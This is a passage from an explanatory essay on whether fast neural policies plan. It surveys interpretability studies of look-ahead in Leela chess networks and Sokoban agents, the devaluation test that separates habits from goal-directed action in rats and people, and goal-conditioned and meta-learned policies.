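*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes one such method, which transformers learned when trained to find connections in graphs. For each point in the graph, the network stored the set of points reachable from it, and later layers merged these sets. If every merge joins two stretches of equal length, the reach doubles each time, so ten merges cover about a thousand steps. In practice, the transformers struggled more as the graphs grew, and neither larger models nor written intermediate steps solved the problem. *Transformers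 Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) theoretically relates the number of layers to how far away a network can detect a goal. When the goal is within that distance, the policy moves to the neighboring point closest to the goal.

A chess network has a harder task, because its input contains only the current position and it would have to work out the later ones. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 three-move lines and about 24 million five-move lines. Leela's network passes 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares from one layer to the next. That is about 49,000 in all, or fewer than two for each three-move line. So the network can't examine every line separately, even three moves deep, but it could follow a few well-chosen ones.

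### Tracing a future move through Leela's network

To find such lines, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions have at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network solved and a weaker Leela network could not. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the third move is the rook's checkmate on h4.

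Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching, which tests which parts of a computation affect the result. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output, and Leela's network has separate activations for each square. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a copy corrupted by a small change, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the corrupted run into the normal run and let the normal run finish. If the winning move became less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

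In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the winning move, $\ln \tfrac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, by 1.88 on average. This would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the changed square and the square where the first move lands. Those effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent. In the knight puzzle, the most important square was at first h6, where the corrupted board differed, then h4, where the rook gives mate, and finally g6, where the knight lands.

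The second method removes connections between squares. A transformer moves information from one square to another through attention heads, and Leela's network has 360 of them. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes between them. Head 12 in layer 12 often has its largest weight on the path from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the weight on that path to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

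Some heads also follow the movement of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the information leaving its target square through the rook heads, except to the square the rook came from. The network could then still represent the move but not what the rook would attack afterwards. Blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece made little difference.

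The third method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues' probe identified the third move's target square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this result alone would be weak evidence of look-ahead. Patching and ablation show that the network uses information on that square, and the probe shows that this information includes the third move's target.

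The evidence is less clear for the opponent's reply, even though the reply determines whether a sacrifice works. Patching the square of this second move had no comparable effect, perhaps because the replies were mostly obvious. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. Filtering reduced the share of these puzzles from 53 to 17 percent. In the rest, the reply usually captures a sacrificed piece.

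### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer solutions. The fifth move's square affected the network's first move in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe could also identify the seventh move's square more often than in a network with random weights, but its accuracy was low, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

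The size of the effect depended on the pattern of the moves, whereas a tree search would handle every line with the same code. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else. Cruz found signs of the same dependence for moves one to three, three to five and five to seven, which suggests a mechanism that the network reuses at different depths. But no single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square. Head 12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't.

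Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, which Jenner and colleagues had left open. In 609 puzzles, the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. One would expect this if the network rates a first move partly by its follow-up and lowers that move's probability when it rates the follow-up worse.

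Still, Cruz couldn't determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces makes a sacrifice promising, so the follow-up square would matter because it is part of that arrangement. This explanation is less likely because the heads that track piece movements carry information about what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't reached yet.

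### Winning moves that the final layers drop

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that even when the network looks ahead successfully, it often doesn't play the move it has found. They read a move from every layer of the same Leela network by skipping all later layers and passing the activations straight to the output that selects moves. This gave them a series of players, each using one more layer than the last, which they entered in a tournament.

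| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

More than half of the full network's rating comes from the last three layers. This rise begins in layer 12, where the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found passes on information about the third move. That is consistent with look-ahead playing an important role, but those layers also do many other things.

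The final layer adds 598 points, yet in some puzzles an earlier layer ranks the winning move first and the full network plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". To ensure that the network could handle the winning line, they included only puzzles where it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent after the earlier moves had been played. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3 percent, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

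They repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Removing the single connection in head 12 of layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. A probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on puzzles the network solved. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final computation on each square must have replaced it.

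An earlier layer could also have ranked the winning move first by luck, since middle layers tend to favor checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they removed the connection in head 12, the move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, so its ranking there depended on look-ahead through that connection. In the others, the network may have used different connections or no look-ahead.

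Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a general preference for safe play, so they scored moves with terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king and the threats made by the opponent. Early and middle layers favored moves that created threats, while late layers put more weight on avoiding danger. The researchers then found a direction in the activations along which the network puts more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in layer 13 the opposite way. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

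With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 it had solved before, raising the share solved from 88.6 to about 92 percent. It also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than recover solutions that the last layer had dropped. Puzzles reward sacrifices and checks, so playing more aggressively would solve some of them without any better look-ahead. The experiment shows that caution can keep the network from playing a solution it has computed, but this probably happens less often than the 71.7 percent estimate.

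When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its simulations went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. They think the network misses the move because such positions probably never came up in training, and a caution that works well in ordinary games carried over to them.

### Separate pathways for rival moves

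Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a newer Leela network, BT4, handles several candidate moves. They broke its computations down into features, patterns of activation that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each move, they removed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected its probability. They call these features, with the connections between them, the move's reasoning pathway.

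The pathways of the network's top two moves shared few features. On average, 7.05 percent of the features in either pathway were in both, or about 13 of each move's 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63 percent. In those positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1 percent on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8 percent. The network thus seems to evaluate its candidate moves in parallel and compare them mainly at the end, when it turns scores into probabilities.

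This is closer to a comparison of options than Jenner and colleagues' single line, but it doesn't show that the network scores the options on a common scale, as a tree search does at the end of each line. The network could instead add up different reasons for different moves, such as an exposed king for one and a loose pawn for another.

One of Lin and colleagues' examples suggests that the network was not looking ahead in that position. White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture on g7. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7 percent. Removing only the internal feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. A search one move deep would find the mate with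 or without the pawn.

In the same position, Black's rook doesn't defend h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for rook defense onto that square, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent. The network therefore computes something relevant to whether Black can recapture, but checkmate alone doesn't determine which move it chooses.

Another chess network, Maia-3, provides weak evidence about how far ahead such networks look. It imitates human players at whatever rating it is given. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed attention heads one by one and found that later layers mattered more at higher ratings, even for quiet moves and blunders. This shift was about the same for mates in one, two and three moves, although it should have been larger for longer combinations if a higher rating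 made the network search further ahead. Maia-3 learned from people's games, so the result may not carry over to networks distilled from search.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Researchers have described planning in more detail in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. These networks learned from rewards alone, not by distillation. They also have memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor internal search. A stack of three layers runs three times before every action, and its activations carry over to the next step.

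Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes on the agent's internal activations to predict, for each square of the level, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a longer route replaced a blocked one before the agent acted. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with the extra computation.

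To test whether these plans affect behavior, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activations to encode "never" along the short route and the required direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 percent of cases where the routes were for the agent itself, and in 80.6 percent where they were for a box. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, respectively.

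Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the method to the weights of a similar network. Its activations form grids the size of the level, and in many of them a high value on a square means "push the box on this square to the right", or in another direction. The network builds a plan in four steps:

- It marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
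- The weights extend each route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- Where two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Erasing the values stored in the 59 grids that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 grids. Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

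Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It does generate options, reject bad ones and choose among the rest, but the claim is weaker when it comes to the objective. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, yet the strength of a route inside the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network represents the targets explicitly, but its preference for shorter routes comes from the order in which its computations finish.

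Sokoban also suits this method better than chess. It has no opponent, and what happens on a square depends only on its neighbors, so the same small set of weights can extend a route anywhere in the level. The network can continue planning over several steps, while a chess policy has to produce its move in a single pass.

### Plans before and after written reasoning

A language model can also plan in the text it writes before acting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares GPT-OSS-20B's activations before and after it reasoned about its route through a grid. A decoder used activations from one of these points to predict the model's next ten moves together. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 percent from those after it, compared with 25 percent by chance.

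The reverse was true when the decoder had to get five or more moves right in a row: activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. The decoder got five right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. The reasoning seems to replace a rough plan for the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step. However, a decoder might also get several moves right in a row using only the general direction of the goal, so these figures don't show that the model had compared routes.

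It is also unclear whether the decoded plans guide the model's actions. In preliminary patching experiments, replacing activations in a single layer didn't change what the model did. Only replacing them in all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain points in the text. In the Sokoban and Leela studies, much more specific changes altered behavior.

### The missing objective

Leela's policy network meets part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It represents possible future moves, sometimes along two competing lines of play, and these representations affect which move it chooses. But the definition also requires the system to represent an objective and use it to score its options, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

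The network's value output estimates who will win. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network plays. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared their values would nearly always correct the mistake. So in these positions, the policy output isn't choosing the move with the better value. Training doesn't require it to, because the loss doesn't penalize the two outputs for disagreeing.

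Nobody has found a single edit to Leela's network that would make it play to lose, as reversing the score would in a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues' change to layer 13 comes closest, but it makes the network less cautious without changing which result it plays for. So the evidence supports a short, selective look-ahead whose results compete with learned habits, rather than the general tree search that Hubinger and colleagues thought strong chess would need. The network may still have a scoring step that these methods can't detect, perhaps one spread over many features. Hubinger and colleagues warned that it would be hard to tell whether a network is an "optimizer" without a precise general definition of the term.

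## What a fast policy does when the rules or the goal change

An experimenter can find out whether a system acts for the sake of an outcome by changing the outcome and watching what the system does next, without looking inside it. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may expect the food and want it, or past rewards may have made pressing an automatic response to the lever. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as the food stays attractive, so psychologists built a test of this kind for animals to distinguish them.

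### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told the two apart by making the food unattractive. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from pairing them with an injection that made the rats ill.

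Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The rats had received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second, and the result was the same in both.

Both the control group and the test group had fallen ill, so the difference between them can't be explained by illness making the rats less active. Withholding the food was just as important, because if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned by trial and error that it now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

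In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that rats passed this test after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. The overtrained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, which psychologists call a habit. The training procedure also matters. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that one common procedure produces habits after about 360 rewarded responses, while rats in another were still goal-directed after about 1,054. In the second procedure, the rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and about half the tones ended without one. When Bouton's group changed the procedure so that every tone offered a pellet, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their actions once the reward is predictable. Habits can also disappear when the surroundings change or an unexpected reward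 arrives.

Even two actions in the same sequence can differ in whether they are goal-directed. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar water, or the reverse. Half of them fell ill right after drinking it, and the next day these rats did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats reduced the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness. So the test shows whether a particular action is goal-directed at a particular time, and the result may not hold for everything the animal does.

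### Trouble with the test in people

Researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of overtraining in people. In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept going. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to show that extra practice creates habits, two of them with this same task. In one of the five experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and extra practice didn't make the students more likely to keep pressing to protect it.

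Two later groups also failed to reproduce the 2009 result. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that, with repetition, people's responses felt more automatic but were no more habitual on the test. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward.

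Researchers disagree about the reason. In two of the failed replications, most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack no matter how long they had practiced, so perhaps one day is enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) suspect instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced the snacks with money and turned one reward into a loss. Among 107 people, three days of practice again had no more effect than one, but this time most participants changed their behavior. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

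If Vázquez-Millán and colleagues are right, a person acting entirely for a goal can still fail the test because they didn't register the change. The same problem arises when testing a chess program.

### Stored values and computed values

*Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains habits by distinguishing two ways an animal can evaluate an action. The animal can store a value for each action and adjust it after every reward, or it can compute the value when needed from a model of what the action leads to.

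Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives standard equations for both. A learner of the first kind, called model-free, stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A model-based learner knows the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of each result, and computes

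$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the situation that follows.

Suppose every press produces a pellet worth 1, so the stored value of pressing has risen to 1. The experimenter then makes pellets repulsive, with a value of −1, while the lever is out of reach. The model-based rat predicts that pressing leads to a pellet, so it now values pressing at −1. The model-free rat has had no chance to press and update its stored value, which is still 1. During the test, ten presses without food reduce that value to 0.35 if the learning rate is 0.1, but the same drop occurs in the control group. Only a model can produce the difference that Adams and Dickinson saw between their groups.

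Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Stored values are unreliable at first because they take a lot of experience to learn. With practice they become accurate, while a search through many future steps remains prone to error. This explains why long training can turn an action into a habit, and why the last action before a reward stays sensitive for longer, since a one-step search is easy. Balleine and colleagues instead attribute their result to a separate emotional response to cues close to the reward.

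A distilled chess network resembles the model-free system because it reuses the results of earlier computation. But unlike a table of stored values, which has no entry for a new situation, the network plays well in positions it has never encountered. It may also look a few moves ahead inside its layers, so it is worth testing how far its play adapts.

### Chess with unfamiliar pieces

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move, using positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn is promoted, such as positions with three white queens or with both of a player's bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on the kinds of position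 they had removed and on stranger ones, playing its most probable move without checking whether it was legal.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% | 87% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 68% | 85% |
| Games with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30% | 40% |
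| Games with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 31% | 46% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 23% | 52% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2% | 4% |

The network learned how the pieces move, not just which moves were common in its training positions. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only 4 illegal moves in 1,000. All 4 moved a pinned piece, which is illegal because it exposes the king to capture. The network made only legal moves in the rest of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

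The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge. Each puzzle has one clearly best move, so disagreeing with Stockfish is nearly always a mistake. Other positions may have several good moves, and a network can play well without choosing the one Stockfish ranks first. The last row probably exaggerates the failure for this reason, because a player with a dozen extra knights can win in many ways. The clearest comparison is on the puzzles, where the network's agreement with Stockfish fell by only three percentage points.

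These positions all keep the usual goal and test whether the network can still pursue it in unfamiliar circumstances. If it can't, we could learn little from its failure under a new goal.

### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 is a chess variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, the same for both sides. The goal is still checkmate, but memorized openings are useless. Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, play Chess960 against other programs on Lichess. It was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess, and they concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle.

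Mészáros and colleagues had their network play 100 full games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61 percent in ordinary chess, finishing third of the six players, and 36 percent in Chess960, finishing fifth. A full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game, and the network still played worse in the positions that followed, so unfamiliar openings can't be the whole explanation.

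The network's first moves do look like habits. When Mészáros and colleagues showed it the 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced either the queen's pawn or the pawn to its left by two squares in 695 of them. Stockfish chose one of these moves in only 267. Both are standard ways to open an ordinary game, and the network relied on them even where the pieces behind the pawns gave a reason to play something else.

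On Lichess, however, the network of Mészáros and colleagues had nearly the same rating in ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). But its opponents in ordinary chess had an average rating of 1572 and were mostly programs, while those in Chess960 averaged 2041 and more than half were people. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both players. Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, so games against it are a better measure of how much strength the network lost.

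In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. They trained probes on its activations to recognize six ideas from chess strategy, such as a well-placed knight that enemy pawns can't drive away. The best type of probe recognized such knights with 84 percent accuracy in ordinary positions and 72 percent in Chess960. For the other five ideas, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network memorized patterns instead of learning general concepts. But they trained these probes only on ordinary positions, so accuracy could also have fallen because the network represents the same ideas slightly differently in unusual ones.

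Poor play in Chess960 is weak evidence about whether the network has a goal, because even a person who badly wants to win will play worse in an unfamiliar game.

### Changing how the game is won

Horde comes closer to the psychologists' test. White has 36 pawns and no other pieces, and wins as usual by checkmating Black's king. Black has the normal pieces and wins by capturing everything White has, since White has no king to checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues had trained their network only on games in which both sides had a king.

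Stockfish couldn't serve as the opponent, because it also plays for checkmate and can't play Horde at all. Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version adapted to chess variants, at five low levels of skill. The network came last with 15 percent of the points, although about 96 percent of its moves were legal. According to the table of results, it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black. (The text of the paper gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colors.)

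The network did better as Black, the side with the new goal, which Mészáros and colleagues take as a sign of adaptation. But every program in the tournament won more often as Black, and Black won 58 percent of all games. The network could also have won as Black out of habit, since capturing undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess and is also what Black needs to do in Horde. A more demanding test would use a game in which the habit works against the goal, such as antichess, where a player wins by losing all their pieces. A network that kept capturing there would be acting out of habit, like the overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever.

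Stockfish's failure shows that a system can plan and still be unable to respond to a new goal that nobody has given it. Adams and Dickinson changed what the food was worth to the rats themselves, and a fair test for chess programs must make a similar change inside the program. A plain tree search passes such a test once a programmer reverses its score for checkmate, whereas nobody has found a corresponding edit for a distilled network. More training might teach the network to play Horde, but the psychologists' test excludes relearning.

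An engine like AlphaZero falls in between, because its search also relies on its network's value estimates. If a programmer reverses only the score for finished games, the engine would respond to the new goal only where its search reaches the end of the game. Its network would still give high values to positions where it is close to giving checkmate. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the mate is only three moves away, so the search would probably find it and the engine would avoid it. In the opening, where the search would rarely reach the end of the game, the old estimates would still determine nearly every move.

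Kenton and colleagues similarly define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The chess networks do badly by this standard. Some equally fast policies do much better because their training varied the goal or the effects of their actions.

### Policies that receive the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current situation $s$ and a goal $g$, and gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ for each action. The robot controller LePlanner works this way, taking its goal as an image. A fully amortized policy can be goal-conditioned without simulating anything before it acts. In the notation of amortized optimization, the goal becomes part of the context $x$.

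Engineers train such a policy on many different goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method that turns even failures into training examples. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another, the attempt still shows how to reach the second spot, so the training program stores it again with that spot as the goal.

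Varying the goal changes what a policy has to learn. In the earlier 100-by-100 maze, the table of moves for one exit took 20,000 bits. A map of the maze takes about as much, with one bit for each of the 19,800 places where a wall could stand between neighboring squares. If any of the 10,000 squares can be the goal, the tables take 200 million bits in total, but the map stays the same size. A network too small to hold all those tables has to learn something more compact, which could be a map and a way to find routes on it.

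A policy that takes its goal as an input can pass a version of the devaluation test. If someone replaces the goal, the same weights immediately produce moves toward the new one, with no need to learn from new rewards. This works only if the input can express the new goal. A policy trained to reach squares, for example, has no input for "avoid this square". The policy may also respond badly to goals unlike those in its training, or it may have learned to pursue something other than the goal it receives.

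Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved that a policy that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain information about how its environment works. Their theorem makes assumptions about both the environment and the policy:

- The environment has a finite number of states, which the policy can observe fully. The next state depends only on the current state and action, by probabilities that never change.
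- At least two actions are available, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The goals include long sequences of steps and choices between such sequences. The number of steps, $n$, is the depth of the goal.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the policy's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, someone who can only give the policy goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

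$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and the policy achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000.

The proof treats the robot's choices between goals as bets on what its actions will do. Suppose the robot's "left" action has an unknown probability of moving it through a certain door. The experimenter offers a choice between two goals for the next 100 attempts: pass through the door at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. The two goals start with different actions, so the robot's first move shows which one it chose. If the true probability is 0.7, "more than $k$" is the better bet for every $k$ up to 69, and "at most $k$" is better from 70 on. By varying $k$ and noting where the robot switches, the experimenter learns that the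 probability is close to 0.7. The theorem requires that the robot can always get back to the starting state because otherwise it might not be able to make all 100 attempts.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for single-step goals. A policy can succeed at these by picking the action most likely to work, without encoding how likely it is to work. This fits the maze example, where the map becomes useful only once the goals are varied enough.

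Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained policies in small simulated environments. The theorem doesn't cover policies that fail completely at some goals, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from them.

Here, "contains a world model" means only that an observer can work out a world model from the policy's choices, so the theorem would also apply to a giant table that listed the right action for every goal. The theorem shows that a policy can't respond competently to many long-term goals unless its choices depend on what its actions lead to, but it doesn't show that the network simulates future states before it acts. It also doesn't cover Leela's policy network, whose input can't express a goal.

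### Policies that adapt through memory

A goal-conditioned policy needs someone to state the new goal. A meta-learned policy can notice from its own results that something has changed. It is usually a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a memory from each step to the next. If $h_t$ is the content of the memory at step $t$, then

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

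where $s_t$ is what the network currently observes, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its last action and the reward it received for it.

Training consists of many short episodes. At the start of each one, the program draws a new task at random and clears the network's memory. The network acts for a while, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the total reward across episodes. Since the network isn't given the identity of the task, it can do well only by using early results to guide later actions. After training, the weights stay fixed and all further learning happens in the memory, while each decision is still a single short computation.

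Two slot machines are a small enough example to work through by hand. Each machine pays 1 or nothing, with its own fixed probability, and before any pulls every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $w$ payouts in $m$ pulls of one machine, Bayes' rule gives a chance of $(w+1)/(m+2)$ that its next pull pays out.

Suppose the left machine has paid out 5 times in 9 pulls, nobody has tried the right one, and two pulls remain. The left machine has a $6/11 \approx 0.545$ chance of paying out, and the right one has a $1/2$ chance. The left machine looks better for the next pull, but the player also has to consider the final pull.

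If the player pulls the left machine and it pays out, its estimate rises to $7/12$. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to $1/2$, level with the right machine. The expected total from both pulls is

$$\frac{6}{11} + \frac{6}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{12} + \frac{5}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 1.091 .$$

If the player tries the right machine and it pays out, its estimate rises to $2/3$, and the player pulls it again. If it doesn't, the player goes back to the left machine. The expected total is

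$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{11} = 1.106 .$$

The best choice is therefore the machine that is less likely to pay out right now, because trying it gives information that helps with the last pull. A planner would find this by comparing the possible futures. A meta-learned network can learn to make the same choice directly from the record in its memory, because training on many pairs of machines rewards that choice.

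Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close such networks come to optimal behavior on prediction tasks and slot-machine problems where the optimum can be computed. The recurrent networks they trained behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. They also trained a translation from the internal states of one system to those of the other and checked whether the translated system still produced the right outputs. The two systems could approximately simulate each other. So a network can learn to keep track of evidence much as an ideal learner does, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

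Optimal play within the training tasks can look like a habit outside them. Suppose a machine has paid out 40 times in 50 pulls and then never pays out again. A player who assumes the probabilities never change needs 31 failures in a row before their estimate of the machine's payout probability falls below 0.5, the estimate for an untried machine. If the machine had paid out 4 times in 5 pulls, 4 failures would be enough. Long success makes this player slower to change, much as overtraining does to a rat.

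Training on tasks in which machines sometimes break would produce a very different policy. Suppose a working machine pays out 80 percent of the time and has a 5 percent chance of breaking permanently before each pull. After two failures in a row, the chance that the next pull pays out is only 29 percent, so the best policy tries the other machine. Both policies are equally fast, and each is optimal for the tasks it was trained on, but only this one was trained on tasks that could change partway through.

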